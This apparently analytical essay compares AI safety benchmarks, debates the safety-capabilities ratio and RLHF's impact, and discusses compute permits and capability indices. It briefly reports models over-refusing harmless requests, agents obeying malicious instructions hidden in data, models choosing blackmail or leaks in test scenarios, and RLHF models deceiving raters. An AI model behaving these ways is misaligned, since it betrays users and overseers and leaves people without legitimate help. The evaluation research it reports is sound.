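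Even the 47 percent overstates the case for a single measure of safety, because the leading factor is hard to interpret as safety. Moving a model along this factor, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, improves some safety scores and worsens another. Models that scored well on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, also tended to score well on SORRY-Bench, a similar test (a correlation of 0.89). But they tended to do badly on the over-refusal benchmark, whose correlations with those two tests were −0.67 and −0.77. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off in a different set of models and tests, with an average correlation of −0.42.

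The second factor was truthfulness, which was almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01). The third, contextual harm, overlapped with strictness but did not show the same trade-off with over-refusal. The evidence for a third factor is weaker because some of the statistical criteria supported only two, though all of them ruled out a single factor.

Averaging the benchmarks would hide the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Five of the eight tests reward refusing harmful requests, and only one penalises over-refusal. On those six, a useless model that refused everything would average 83 percent, higher than a model that handled 80 percent of the requests in every test correctly.

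These tests disagree because they measure different things, not because of random noise. Each test gives fairly stable results. About ten well-chosen questions were enough to reproduce a model's position on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or the over-refusal test quite accurately, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

### When the model can act

Agents are AI systems that can act, for example by sending emails or running code. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks for agent safety and ran 12 models on four of them. The four benchmarks' rankings of the models had a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale where 1 means all the rankings match and a value close to 0 means they have nothing in common. Random rankings would agree at least that well about 94 percent of the time.

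Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, followed this with a larger comparison. Three of their benchmarks covered the same 18 models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for a user. Here are five of the models, with 1 as the safest possible score:

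| Model | R-Judge (harmless records correctly cleared) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. Part of the reason may be that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A small model that tries to commit fraud and gets the steps wrong can therefore look safer than a competent one that succeeds.

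R-Judge also has a problem with its official score, called F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all of them, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 301/571, or 0.527, and its F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored had a lower F1, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The reasoning model o3-mini cleared 97 percent of the safe records but had an F1 of only 0.702. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records is a fairer measure, and it gives the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

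Small comparisons can also mislead. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Li and colleagues also tested only 12 models, so their result is better evidence against strong agreement than against any agreement.

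Two tests did agree when they measured nearly the same behaviour. Scores on AgentHarm and on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97, but it suggests that a narrow property such as compliance with harmful requests can be measured in more than one way. That would help a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from helping criminals, even if it provides little information about the chatbot's honesty or bias.

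### Combining several scores into one

Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove the tests are badly made, because safety may have several dimensions. A car with good brakes can have poor airbags, and that wouldn't mean the brake test was faulty. Wang and colleagues make the same point about agent benchmarks, which they expected to disagree because the benchmarks test different behaviours.

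A single number can still be useful when its parts are unrelated. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up scores for five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not rise and fall together. Doctors can use the total because they have agreed on which signs to include and how many points each is worth.

AI safety has no such agreement, and the choice of weights can change which model ranks higher. With a plain average of the three scores in the table, GPT-4.1 nano beats Claude 3 Haiku by 0.72 to 0.66. If AgentHarm counts double, Claude 3 Haiku wins by 0.70 to 0.64. A company worried about criminal customers might prefer to count AgentHarm double, while one whose agents read untrusted emails might give the most weight to InjecAgent.

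The weights given to different tests matter much less for capability. When tests largely agree, a model near the top of one is usually near the top of the others, so most reasonable averages rank models in a similar order. Capability therefore behaves roughly like a single quantity, even though nobody has identified a physical substance to measure. One proposal for scoring research divides the safety gain by the capability gain. The safety gain in that ratio depends heavily on the choice of test, while the capability gain is fairly stable.

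Some safety comparisons don't need weights. The o3-mini model scored better than Mistral Large on all three tests in the table, so no positive weights could reverse their order. In fictional scenarios where a model had the chance to blackmail someone or leak documents, Mistral Large did so in 85 percent of its decisions and o3-mini in 1 percent. I think it is reasonable to call o3-mini the safer of the two for the behaviours Wang and colleagues tested. But a yardstick also has to rank pairs such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3 Haiku, where each model scored better than the other on at least one test.

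### From a test score to a research line or a harm

All of these studies rank finished models. A model's score reflects its training data, its size, the methods its developer used and how strict the developer wanted it to be, so a ranking does not show which line of research made a model safer. A researcher can get closer to showing this by testing the same model with and without a new method, as *SuperHF* does when it compares ways of training on human feedback.

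Comparing methods on a single model can make some tests useful even if they fail as rankings of models. The Brier score mostly reflects accuracy when researchers compare different models, but it may isolate calibration when they compare calibration methods on one model. Ren and colleagues doubt, however, that researchers can rely on a rule to hold the model constant. Earlier image recognition researchers introduced safety metrics that controlled for capability, but later papers gradually returned to metrics that did not.

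Even a well-controlled gain on a benchmark is a long way from a reduction in harm. Yu and colleagues note that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. They found that 81 percent of the 210 benchmarks test only for risks that people already know about, and that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. A pass rate does not show how often a dangerous request comes up outside the test, so they suggest an adjustment:

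expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are

For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1 percent of test requests for hateful or toxic content and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.14 percent of requests were for hateful or toxic content and 5.93 percent were for sexual content. At these rates, out of a million requests, the model would answer about 69 for hateful or toxic content and 9,000 for sexual content. Its failure rate is only about three times as high for sexual content, but it would fail about 130 times as often because those requests are much more common.

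This calculation assumes that real users' requests are as easy to refuse as the ones in the test. It also leaves out how bad each failure is, so 9,000 sexual stories count 9,000 times as much as one working recipe for a biological weapon. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

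## Can a research line be scored by its ratio of safety to capability gains?

Even from a safety score that reflected severity, a funder could not tell whether the method that raised the score also made the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose that researchers measure effects on both safety and capabilities and prefer work that improves the balance between them, which they loosely describe as a safety-capabilities ratio.

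Under the proposal, a researcher tests how much a method improves a safety metric, such as resistance to malicious inputs. The researcher also tests how much it improves a metric that tracks general capability, such as the share of photos a model labels correctly or its score in Atari games. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a capability gain that is a side effect of safety work.

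Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with a diagram that plots three models by safety and general capability. A researcher wants to improve on model A's safety score. Models B and C both score higher on safety, but only C is also more capable than A. If A scores 50 on both scales, B might score 60 for safety and 50 for capability, while C scores 60 on both. A paper that reported only safety scores would present B and C as equal successes. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider B the clearer improvement. Greater capability can make a model safer or more dangerous, so they don't call C harmful, but they think its overall effect is harder to judge.

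A researcher can sometimes split a mixed goal into its parts. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated or more honest about what it believes. Accuracy is a capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty instead.

### Anomaly detection

Their main example is anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike anything the model learned from. A model that diagnoses skin conditions should flag a photo of a carpet instead of diagnosing it. Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random unusual input a higher alarm score than a random ordinary one. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent.

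Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted how well ordinary image models detect anomalies, measured by AUROC, against their accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photos. More accurate models tended to detect anomalies better, but if the trend continued, a model with 100 percent accuracy would still reach an AUROC of only about 88 percent. To build a better detector than that, researchers need methods that lift models above the trend line.

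The line also gives them a baseline for scoring a method. Suppose AUROC normally rises by half a point for each point of accuracy:

| Method | Gain in accuracy | Gain in AUROC | AUROC gain expected from accuracy | Extra AUROC gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The first and third methods have the same AUROC gain, but the third adds nothing that ordinary capabilities research would not have delivered anyway.

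The proposal is strongest here because anyone with the models can repeat the measurements and the baseline comes from data. One existing method trains detectors on varied outliers, and it greatly improved their ability to spot kinds of anomaly they had never seen. But the calculation doesn't show how much harm an extra point of AUROC prevents.

### Fifteen questions for a paper

Many effects of research don't show up on any benchmark, so Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire that researchers can attach to a paper. Eight of its 15 questions are about how the work might reduce existential risk. In one, researchers describe a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. In another, they tick a box if their method makes a model much less useful, since companies might then refuse to adopt the method.

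Six more questions are about the balance between safety and capability. Researchers must explain how their work helps safety more than capability, and name a way it could hasten dangerous AI. They tick a box if it advances any of a long list of general abilities, including planning, efficiency and helpfulness. They can note any doubts in the last question.

The completed examples show how much judgement this takes. The sheet for a paper on removing trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a secret signal can trigger, warns that reliable removal might lead armies to trust AI more and put it in weapons. Another sheet is for *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish its experiments in a reasonable time, the project modified a popular software library so that the language model GPT-2 generated text more efficiently. The sheet acknowledges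 that this contributes to capabilities research, but the box for efficiency is blank because other tools already offered similar speed-ups.

That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, made by people with an interest in the result. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, an earlier project proposal, raises the same worry. Its author mostly accepted the usual argument that if one researcher doesn't make a capability advance, somebody else will within about six months, but worried that safety researchers might also believe this because they want to carry on with their work. The author knew of no thorough study of the question and suggested that one to four people spend up to two years on it.

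The questionnaire at least makes researchers state their reasoning so that others can dispute it. It doesn't produce a score, and Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single answer can determine whether a paper reduces existential risk.

### A lot of safety with a little capability

In early 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called capabilities and alignment "almost the same thing", because progress on each had helped with the other, according to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. The remark set off an online exchange between Hendrycks and, apparently, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI.

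Christiano disagreed with Altman. He thought the relevant question was how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Reaching that level sooner doesn't help, because the weaker systems were never going to kill anyone. But he also thought it was a mistake to avoid all safety work that has capability side effects. He would rather have 10 units of safety and 1 of capability than 1 of safety and none of capability, where a unit of either is an advance that takes a similar amount of labour to find.

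The comparison depends on how much harm a unit of capability does. If s is the safety gain, c is the capability gain, and w is the harm from one unit of capability, measured in units of safety, then:

net benefit = s − w × c

| Research line | s | c | s/c | Net benefit if w = 2 | If w = 9 | If w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | −2 |
| Pure | 1 | 0 | Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 |

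The mixed line is better whenever w is below 9, but the ratio always ranks the pure line higher. The ratio also doesn't account for size. A line with 100 units of safety and 10 of capability has the same ratio as the mixed line but does ten times as much good or harm.

The ratio also doesn't show whether a research line is clean. The net benefit is positive only if s/c is greater than w, the exchange rate between safety and capability. The mixed line is therefore clean if w is 2 and dirty if w is 12, and nobody has measured w.

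The ratio can also misrank methods that reduce capability. Adversarial training makes image models resist tiny, deliberate changes to a picture, but it usually makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures. If such a method adds 5 units of safety and removes 1 of capability, its ratio is −5, which puts it below every line in the table. Its value under the formula is 5 + w, which is higher than the pure line's at any positive w. But companies may not want a less accurate model, in which case the method would be worth nothing.

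A funder can make some choices without knowing the exchange rate w. As long as extra capability does some harm, model B is better than model C, because B is equally safe and less capable. The funder needs w when one project offers more safety and more capability than another.

### Should researchers avoid capability gains altogether?

Hendrycks agreed that improving the ratio is the underlying goal, but he didn't want researchers to make decisions by estimating it. He thought they should aim to cause as little capability gain as possible. Companies have strong incentives to build more powerful models, and without a strict rule, a researcher who wants to work on an exciting project can easily find reasons to accept its side effects.

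The formula shows roughly when such a rule helps. Suppose w is either 2 or 12, and nobody can tell which. If p is the probability that it is 12, the mixed line has an expected net benefit of 8 − 10p, while the pure line always has a net benefit of 1. The pure line is better only if p is above 70 percent. Someone who thinks w is probably low would therefore give up a lot of safety by following the rule, unless researchers' own estimates are so biased that, without the rule, they would often pick projects much worse than the mixed line.

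Hendrycks and Christiano also disagreed about which side effects to count. Christiano pointed out that companies hesitate to use AI that is unreliable or confidently states falsehoods. Successful work on robustness or honesty therefore makes AI products more valuable, and a rule against all such side effects would exclude much of the work on problems that today's models have. Hendrycks replied that commercial value differs from general capability, which covers skills such as reasoning and planning. He accepted that safer products might sell better and lead to dangerous AI sooner, but thought this effect was very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly.

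Adversarial training can therefore have a negative c if c means accuracy on ImageNet, and a positive c if it means commercial value. ImageNet accuracy is much easier to measure, but commercial value is closer to people's worry that RLHF helped turn language models into a business.

A rough estimate from a related online discussion suggests that the capability side effects of safety work matter little on average. It is based on guesses that people working on existential safety make up 1 to 10 percent of AI researchers and that they advance capabilities a tenth as much as they would if they were trying to. While making one month of safety progress, they bring capabilities forward by 0.001 to 0.01 months, so the ratio of safety to capability gains is 100 to 1,000. If a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good (w = 10), the side effects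 cancel 1 to 10 percent of the benefit.

The guess of a tenth is the most disputed part. Some people think safety researchers have unusually good ideas and contribute far more to capabilities than that. If they contribute ten times as much as the average capabilities researcher, the ratio falls to between 1 and 10, and their side effects cancel or outweigh the benefit. The estimate is also an average, so a particular research line could be much better or worse.

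### A ratio instead of a label

A ratio can separate research lines that a label like "safety" or "dual use" would group together. Most methods for aligning today's models both speed up AI development and improve the chance that it goes well, but they differ greatly in how much they do of each. Two people who agree that RLHF does both can still disagree about the proportions, which are more useful to argue about than the label.

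One problem with sending people to work on safety inside AI companies is that a new employee may look for a project with a very good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to defend to friends. People who have many ideas and readily drop the weak ones are more likely to end up with a good project than people devoted to a single idea.

The ratio depends on what counts as alignment. A company needs a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers, but preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone may require something quite different. Critics of RLHF say it helps a lot with making chatbots behave and not much with controlling a superintelligence. They would therefore give it a low ratio even if they accepted every measurement of how much it improves chatbots' behavior.

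### The dispute over human feedback

RLHF is a good test of whether people can judge a research line ex post, because it is old enough to have had large effects. Once people have chosen which of a model's answers they prefer, the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give those answers higher scores, typically using this formula:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

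If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The reward model scores each answer, so a person no longer has to judge every one.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He had never considered it a full solution. When he began, many researchers thought that training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical, so few were interested in what would go wrong if it worked. He wanted to get a basic version working so that people could study its failures and start fixing them. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer they could not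 check alone.

The case against RLHF is mostly about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. One critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic also argued that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and led to about $10 billion in extra investment in AI.

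Christiano thought this gave RLHF too much credit. ChatGPT was also free, had a convenient chat window, and used a better underlying model than GPT-3. He believed that training it to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also argued that holding back useful methods can backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly when they found out what it could do.

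Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought the arrival of powerful AI forward by a few days, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of that, or at least 4 to 8 weeks, to RLHF.

The formula turns these guesses into the amount of safety progress that RLHF would need to have produced to break even:

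| Estimate | How much sooner powerful AI arrives | Safety progress needed if w = 1 | If w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work | About 3 days | 3 days | 1 month |
| The critic, for RLHF's part in ChatGPT | 4–8 weeks | 4–8 weeks | 9–18 months |

The two rows cover slightly different things, but they show how much the verdicts can differ. If RLHF advanced safety research by six months, it was clean by both estimates when w is 1. When w is 10, it was still clean by Christiano's estimate but dirty by the critic's.

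The value of w may have been lower when Christiano did this work, because losing a week does more harm when many people would have used it to prepare for powerful AI, and few people were preparing in 2018. Christiano thought it might even have been good for the public to wake up to AI a week earlier. Losing a week today could do much more harm. A tonne of CO2, by contrast, counts the same towards total emissions whether it was emitted in 2018 or today.

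### Why hindsight has not settled it

Later events have provided evidence for both sides. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot turned hostile towards some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF, and the critic took its behaviour as a sign that companies needed RLHF to make a viable chatbot. Others blamed poor training data, because earlier models without RLHF had not shown some of the same faults. This was the closest thing to a natural experiment, but nobody outside Microsoft knew exactly how the company had trained the chatbot.

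RLHF was useful enough to become a central part of training leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude, but researchers also identified limits that more feedback may not fix. People disagree about what a good answer is, and the method rewards whatever pleases the people giving feedback. A capable model can also learn to deceive them into approving a bad answer. Christiano's side counts the discovery of such failures as part of the benefit, since researchers can now study them in real systems. Critics think the failures show that the method makes models look safe enough to sell without solving the main problem.

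Christiano accepted that if this whole approach to alignment cannot work, most of the benefits he claimed aren't real. He thought it could work for AI somewhat more capable than people, and that researchers could improve it further. METR thought Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because their capabilities were limited. That is at most weak evidence for the critics, because a method can be a useful step towards safety before it is enough to make powerful models safe.

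People still disagree about the verdict because they disagree about all three quantities in the formula. The capability gain depends on when companies would have adopted RLHF without the early research. The safety gain depends on whether later methods that build on RLHF will control much more powerful systems, and w depends on what people would have done with the extra time. More years of data might settle the question about safety, but they can't show what would have happened if Christiano had worked on something else.

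### When measuring progress speeds it up

Research that only measures AI can have side effects too. In March 2025 METR published a chart of the length of tasks that AI models could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" had been doubling about every seven months. A researcher who had written one of the tasks behind such measurements later argued that the chart had probably increased the danger from AI.

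The argument is about who used METR's time-horizon work. In January 2026, partners at the investment firm Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks, citing METR's work. Journalists used the chart as evidence that AI was not a financial bubble. The researcher compared it to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, said in 2000 that his law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies invested enough to keep up with it. The researcher suspected that AI companies were starting to treat the time horizon the same way.

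Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposed test would miss this effect. Publishing a chart doesn't change any model's score, so c is zero and the ratio is unlimited. Any harm comes from what investors and companies do after they see the chart.

The harm could still be small. In the argument about ChatGPT, Christiano guessed that raising total investment in AI by 2 to 5 percent might bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks. If a 2 percent rise brings it forward by a week, a chart that raised investment by 0.2 percent would do so by about 17 hours. With w at 10, the chart would have to advance safety work by a week to compensate. That seems achievable if it helped many researchers and officials plan better, but nobody knows how much of the investment depended on the chart.

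One reply is that the chart described a trend already under way. It can't have caused progress made before it was published, and companies had strong reasons to build better agents without it. Decision-makers also need the information. METR extrapolated time horizons when it judged that further development after GPT-5.1 would pose a low risk over the following six months, and forecasters used time horizons to estimate when AI might automate programming. The researcher acknowledged that informing governments was the best argument for the chart, since governments probably have more reason than AI companies to protect the public.

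The researcher objected only to some kinds of measurement, and praised METR's tests of monitorability, which is how easily people can detect what a model is doing. To improve its monitorability score, a company has to make its model easier to oversee, while a longer time horizon requires a more capable model. But monitorability tests can't fully replace time-horizon tests. Monitoring that is adequate for an agent that can work alone for ten minutes may fail for one that can work alone for a week, so someone still has to measure how long a company's agent can work alone.

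## Could computing power or model capability be counted as carbon is?

Perhaps regulators could count capability itself, as they count CO2, without working out how much safety came with each gain. One measure of capability is the length of the tasks that an agent can finish alone. Heat waves, droughts and rising seas do very different kinds of harm, but greenhouse gases drive all of them, so one unit covers them all. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that capability plays the same role in AI, increasing threats as different as targeted misinformation, job losses and a machine takeover.

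Greenhouse gases and AI capability both have several sources. The gases come from transport, rice farming and cement, and capability comes from bigger budgets, better training methods and custom chips. Most of the harm from each grows gradually. Each tenth of a degree makes the climate a little worse, and each gain in capability adds some spam, crime and unemployment, so a target of 2°C or a limit of a trillion parameters is partly arbitrary. The essay makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control, but nobody knows where that point is.

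If capability really drives all of these harms, people can act without first agreeing on how many jobs are worth one life, because slowing capability would reduce both losses. But Second Thoughts concedes that people can measure global warming objectively, unlike AI capabilities and especially AI risks.

Even with better measurement, AI would still differ from energy because the capability people want from it is also the source of the danger. People want electricity from a power plant, and CO2 is a by-product, so a wind farm can supply electricity without the CO2. AI has no equivalent of the wind farm, since much of the knowledge that helps a model design a vaccine would also help it design a virus. Safeguards can make some uses of that knowledge harder, much as carbon capture reduces a coal plant's emissions.

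### Permits for computing power

Compute is easier to count than capability. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as one multiplication. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, running at 40 percent of full speed for 30 days, perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. The method resembles estimating a power plant's carbon emissions by multiplying the fuel it burns by an emission factor.

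Joel Christoph proposed a market in computing power in his World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. Cloud companies already record how long each customer uses each chip, so he argues that a regulator could verify the use of computing power much as an inspector measures emissions at a smokestack. His model is the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. The EU issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but it later tightened the cap, and the emissions covered by the market have fallen by about 47 percent.

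Under the proposal, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes and caps the total compute for them in a given period. Developers need tradable permits for that compute. Independent evaluators give each developer a risk multiplier. A developer with strong safeguards needs fewer permits for the same amount of compute, so safety work saves it money. Random audits and rising penalties discourage cheating.

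Suppose two developers plan training runs of the same size, and each permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP before the multiplier:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned run | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Risk multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Permits needed | 40 | 75 |
| Cost at $2 million per permit | $80 million | $150 million |

If the regulator has issued only 100 permits, the two runs cannot both go ahead as planned. Once A has bought 40, B can buy the remaining 60 and shrink its run to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. B can also improve its safeguards until the evaluators lower its multiplier to 1.2, which would make 60 permits enough for the full run.

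All of the difference between A and B comes from the multiplier. Without it, each would need 50 permits, and the market would treat them as equally dangerous. To set the multiplier properly, the evaluators need to know how dangerous each run is. If A's run adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and B's adds 0.3, B's multiplier should be three times A's, but in the table it is less than twice as high. With suitable units, the general rule is:

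permits = compute × multiplier

correct multiplier = risk / compute

permits = compute × (risk / compute) = risk

Multiplying compute by its risk per FLOP cancels out the compute and leaves the risk, so a regulator who could set that multiplier correctly could charge for risk directly, without counting FLOP. Otherwise, the regulator would be charging for compute, adjusted by a guess.

A rough multiplier could still help, for example by rewarding developers who let outsiders test their models or who store them securely. Banking regulators accept rough risk weights for loans. But B would argue hard for whichever safety benchmarks suited it, because $70 million separates its bill from A's, and those benchmarks often disagree. Christoph writes that "compute is not harm" and wants permits to be only one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses.

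### How much capability a FLOP buys

Even a correct multiplier would soon be out of date, because AI software is improving quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues combined models' capability scores with data on their training compute to separate the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. They estimated that each year developers need only about a sixth of the compute they needed the year before to reach the same capability.

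At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A rule that applies only above 10²⁵ FLOP would no longer cover it after about 15 months. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to cut the compute allowed per run by five-sixths every year.

Sammet and Wale's proposed tax has the same weakness, because it is based on parameters multiplied by training data, which is roughly proportional to compute. The tax on a model as capable as ChatGPT would fall from $1 billion to about $167 million after one year and $28 million after two, unless the government kept raising the rate, which they recommend.

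They also considered a tax that rises steeply near the size at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the government sets the tax at $1 trillion for a model of that size, and then an unexpected discovery halves the number of parameters a dangerous model needs. A proportional tax on such a model falls to $500 billion, which is still impossible to pay, but a steep one might fall to $1 million. The more precisely a tax targets one size of model, the worse it fails when the government has guessed the size wrong. A threshold also gives developers an incentive to split one big training run into several small ones, which a proportional tax on data removes.

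Engineers also get more out of a tonne of CO2 than they used to. The most efficient coal plants produce nearly 50% more electricity per tonne than the least efficient. But a tonne of CO2 causes the same warming however much electricity the plant produces. When a better algorithm gets more capability out of a FLOP, it can increase the harm from that FLOP as well as the benefit.

Regulators might try to correct for better algorithms with a conversion factor, like the one for methane. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why one factor would not be enough. Many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. One such improvement is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. In an example with invented numbers, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰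 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator who had tested the design only on small models would count a run of 10²⁵ FLOP as equivalent to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when the true figure was 4 × 10²⁵.

Outsiders also struggle to measure compute because developers usually keep their figures secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most people had assumed they took more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation when it supported the Californian AI bill SB 53, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

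A commenter on the forum LessWrong called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that one such plan assumed developers could safely publish better algorithms, because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters may already be big enough to do so. Another commenter noted that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10²⁶.

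### A threshold for closer inspection

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives compute a more limited role. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category, based on evidence such as benchmark results and number of users.

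Developers of models in the category must test them, including with simulated attacks, and then assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are the same for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP as for one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, so the Act doesn't rank the two models.

I think this is a sensible way to use a poor proxy, because mistakes are fairly easy to correct. The developer of a harmless large model has to do some testing and paperwork, and the Commission can designate a dangerous small one. The threshold still needs updating. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024 took about one thirty-sixth as much two years later. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

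### Merging benchmarks into one score

Measuring capability directly would avoid the problem that better algorithms create for counting compute, because two equally capable models get the same score even if one used less compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining the results of many benchmarks.

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Weak models all score close to zero on it and strong ones all score close to 100 percent, so it can separate only the models in between. Ho and colleagues joined about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale and placed about 200 models on it. They used an S-shaped curve like the one that other researchers fitted to safety questions, but applied it to whole benchmarks:

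expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, but one has a difficulty of 130 and the other 160. A model that scores 73 percent on the easier benchmark has a capability of 140, and a model that scores 27 percent on the harder one has a capability of 150. The second model is stronger despite its lower score, and the two were never evaluated on the same benchmark. The statistical method estimates the difficulties and capabilities together, linking the benchmarks through models that were evaluated on several of them.

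Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. On a benchmark with the slope in the example, a 20-point rise raises a model's score from 50 to 88 percent.

The index is good at showing changes of pace. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to late 2025 as in the two years before. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, which might give early warning if AI began to improve itself quickly.

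Capability scores are less good at showing why the pace changed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the speed-up of 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. Both explanations fit the same scores, though they have very different implications for what happens next.

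The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can train a model to do well on particular tests, and the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Even with perfect tests, index points could not be counted like tonnes of carbon. Two models that each score 150 do not add up to 300, and there is no evidence that going from 130 to 140 adds as much danger as going from 170 to 180.

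### OpenAI's case for perplexity

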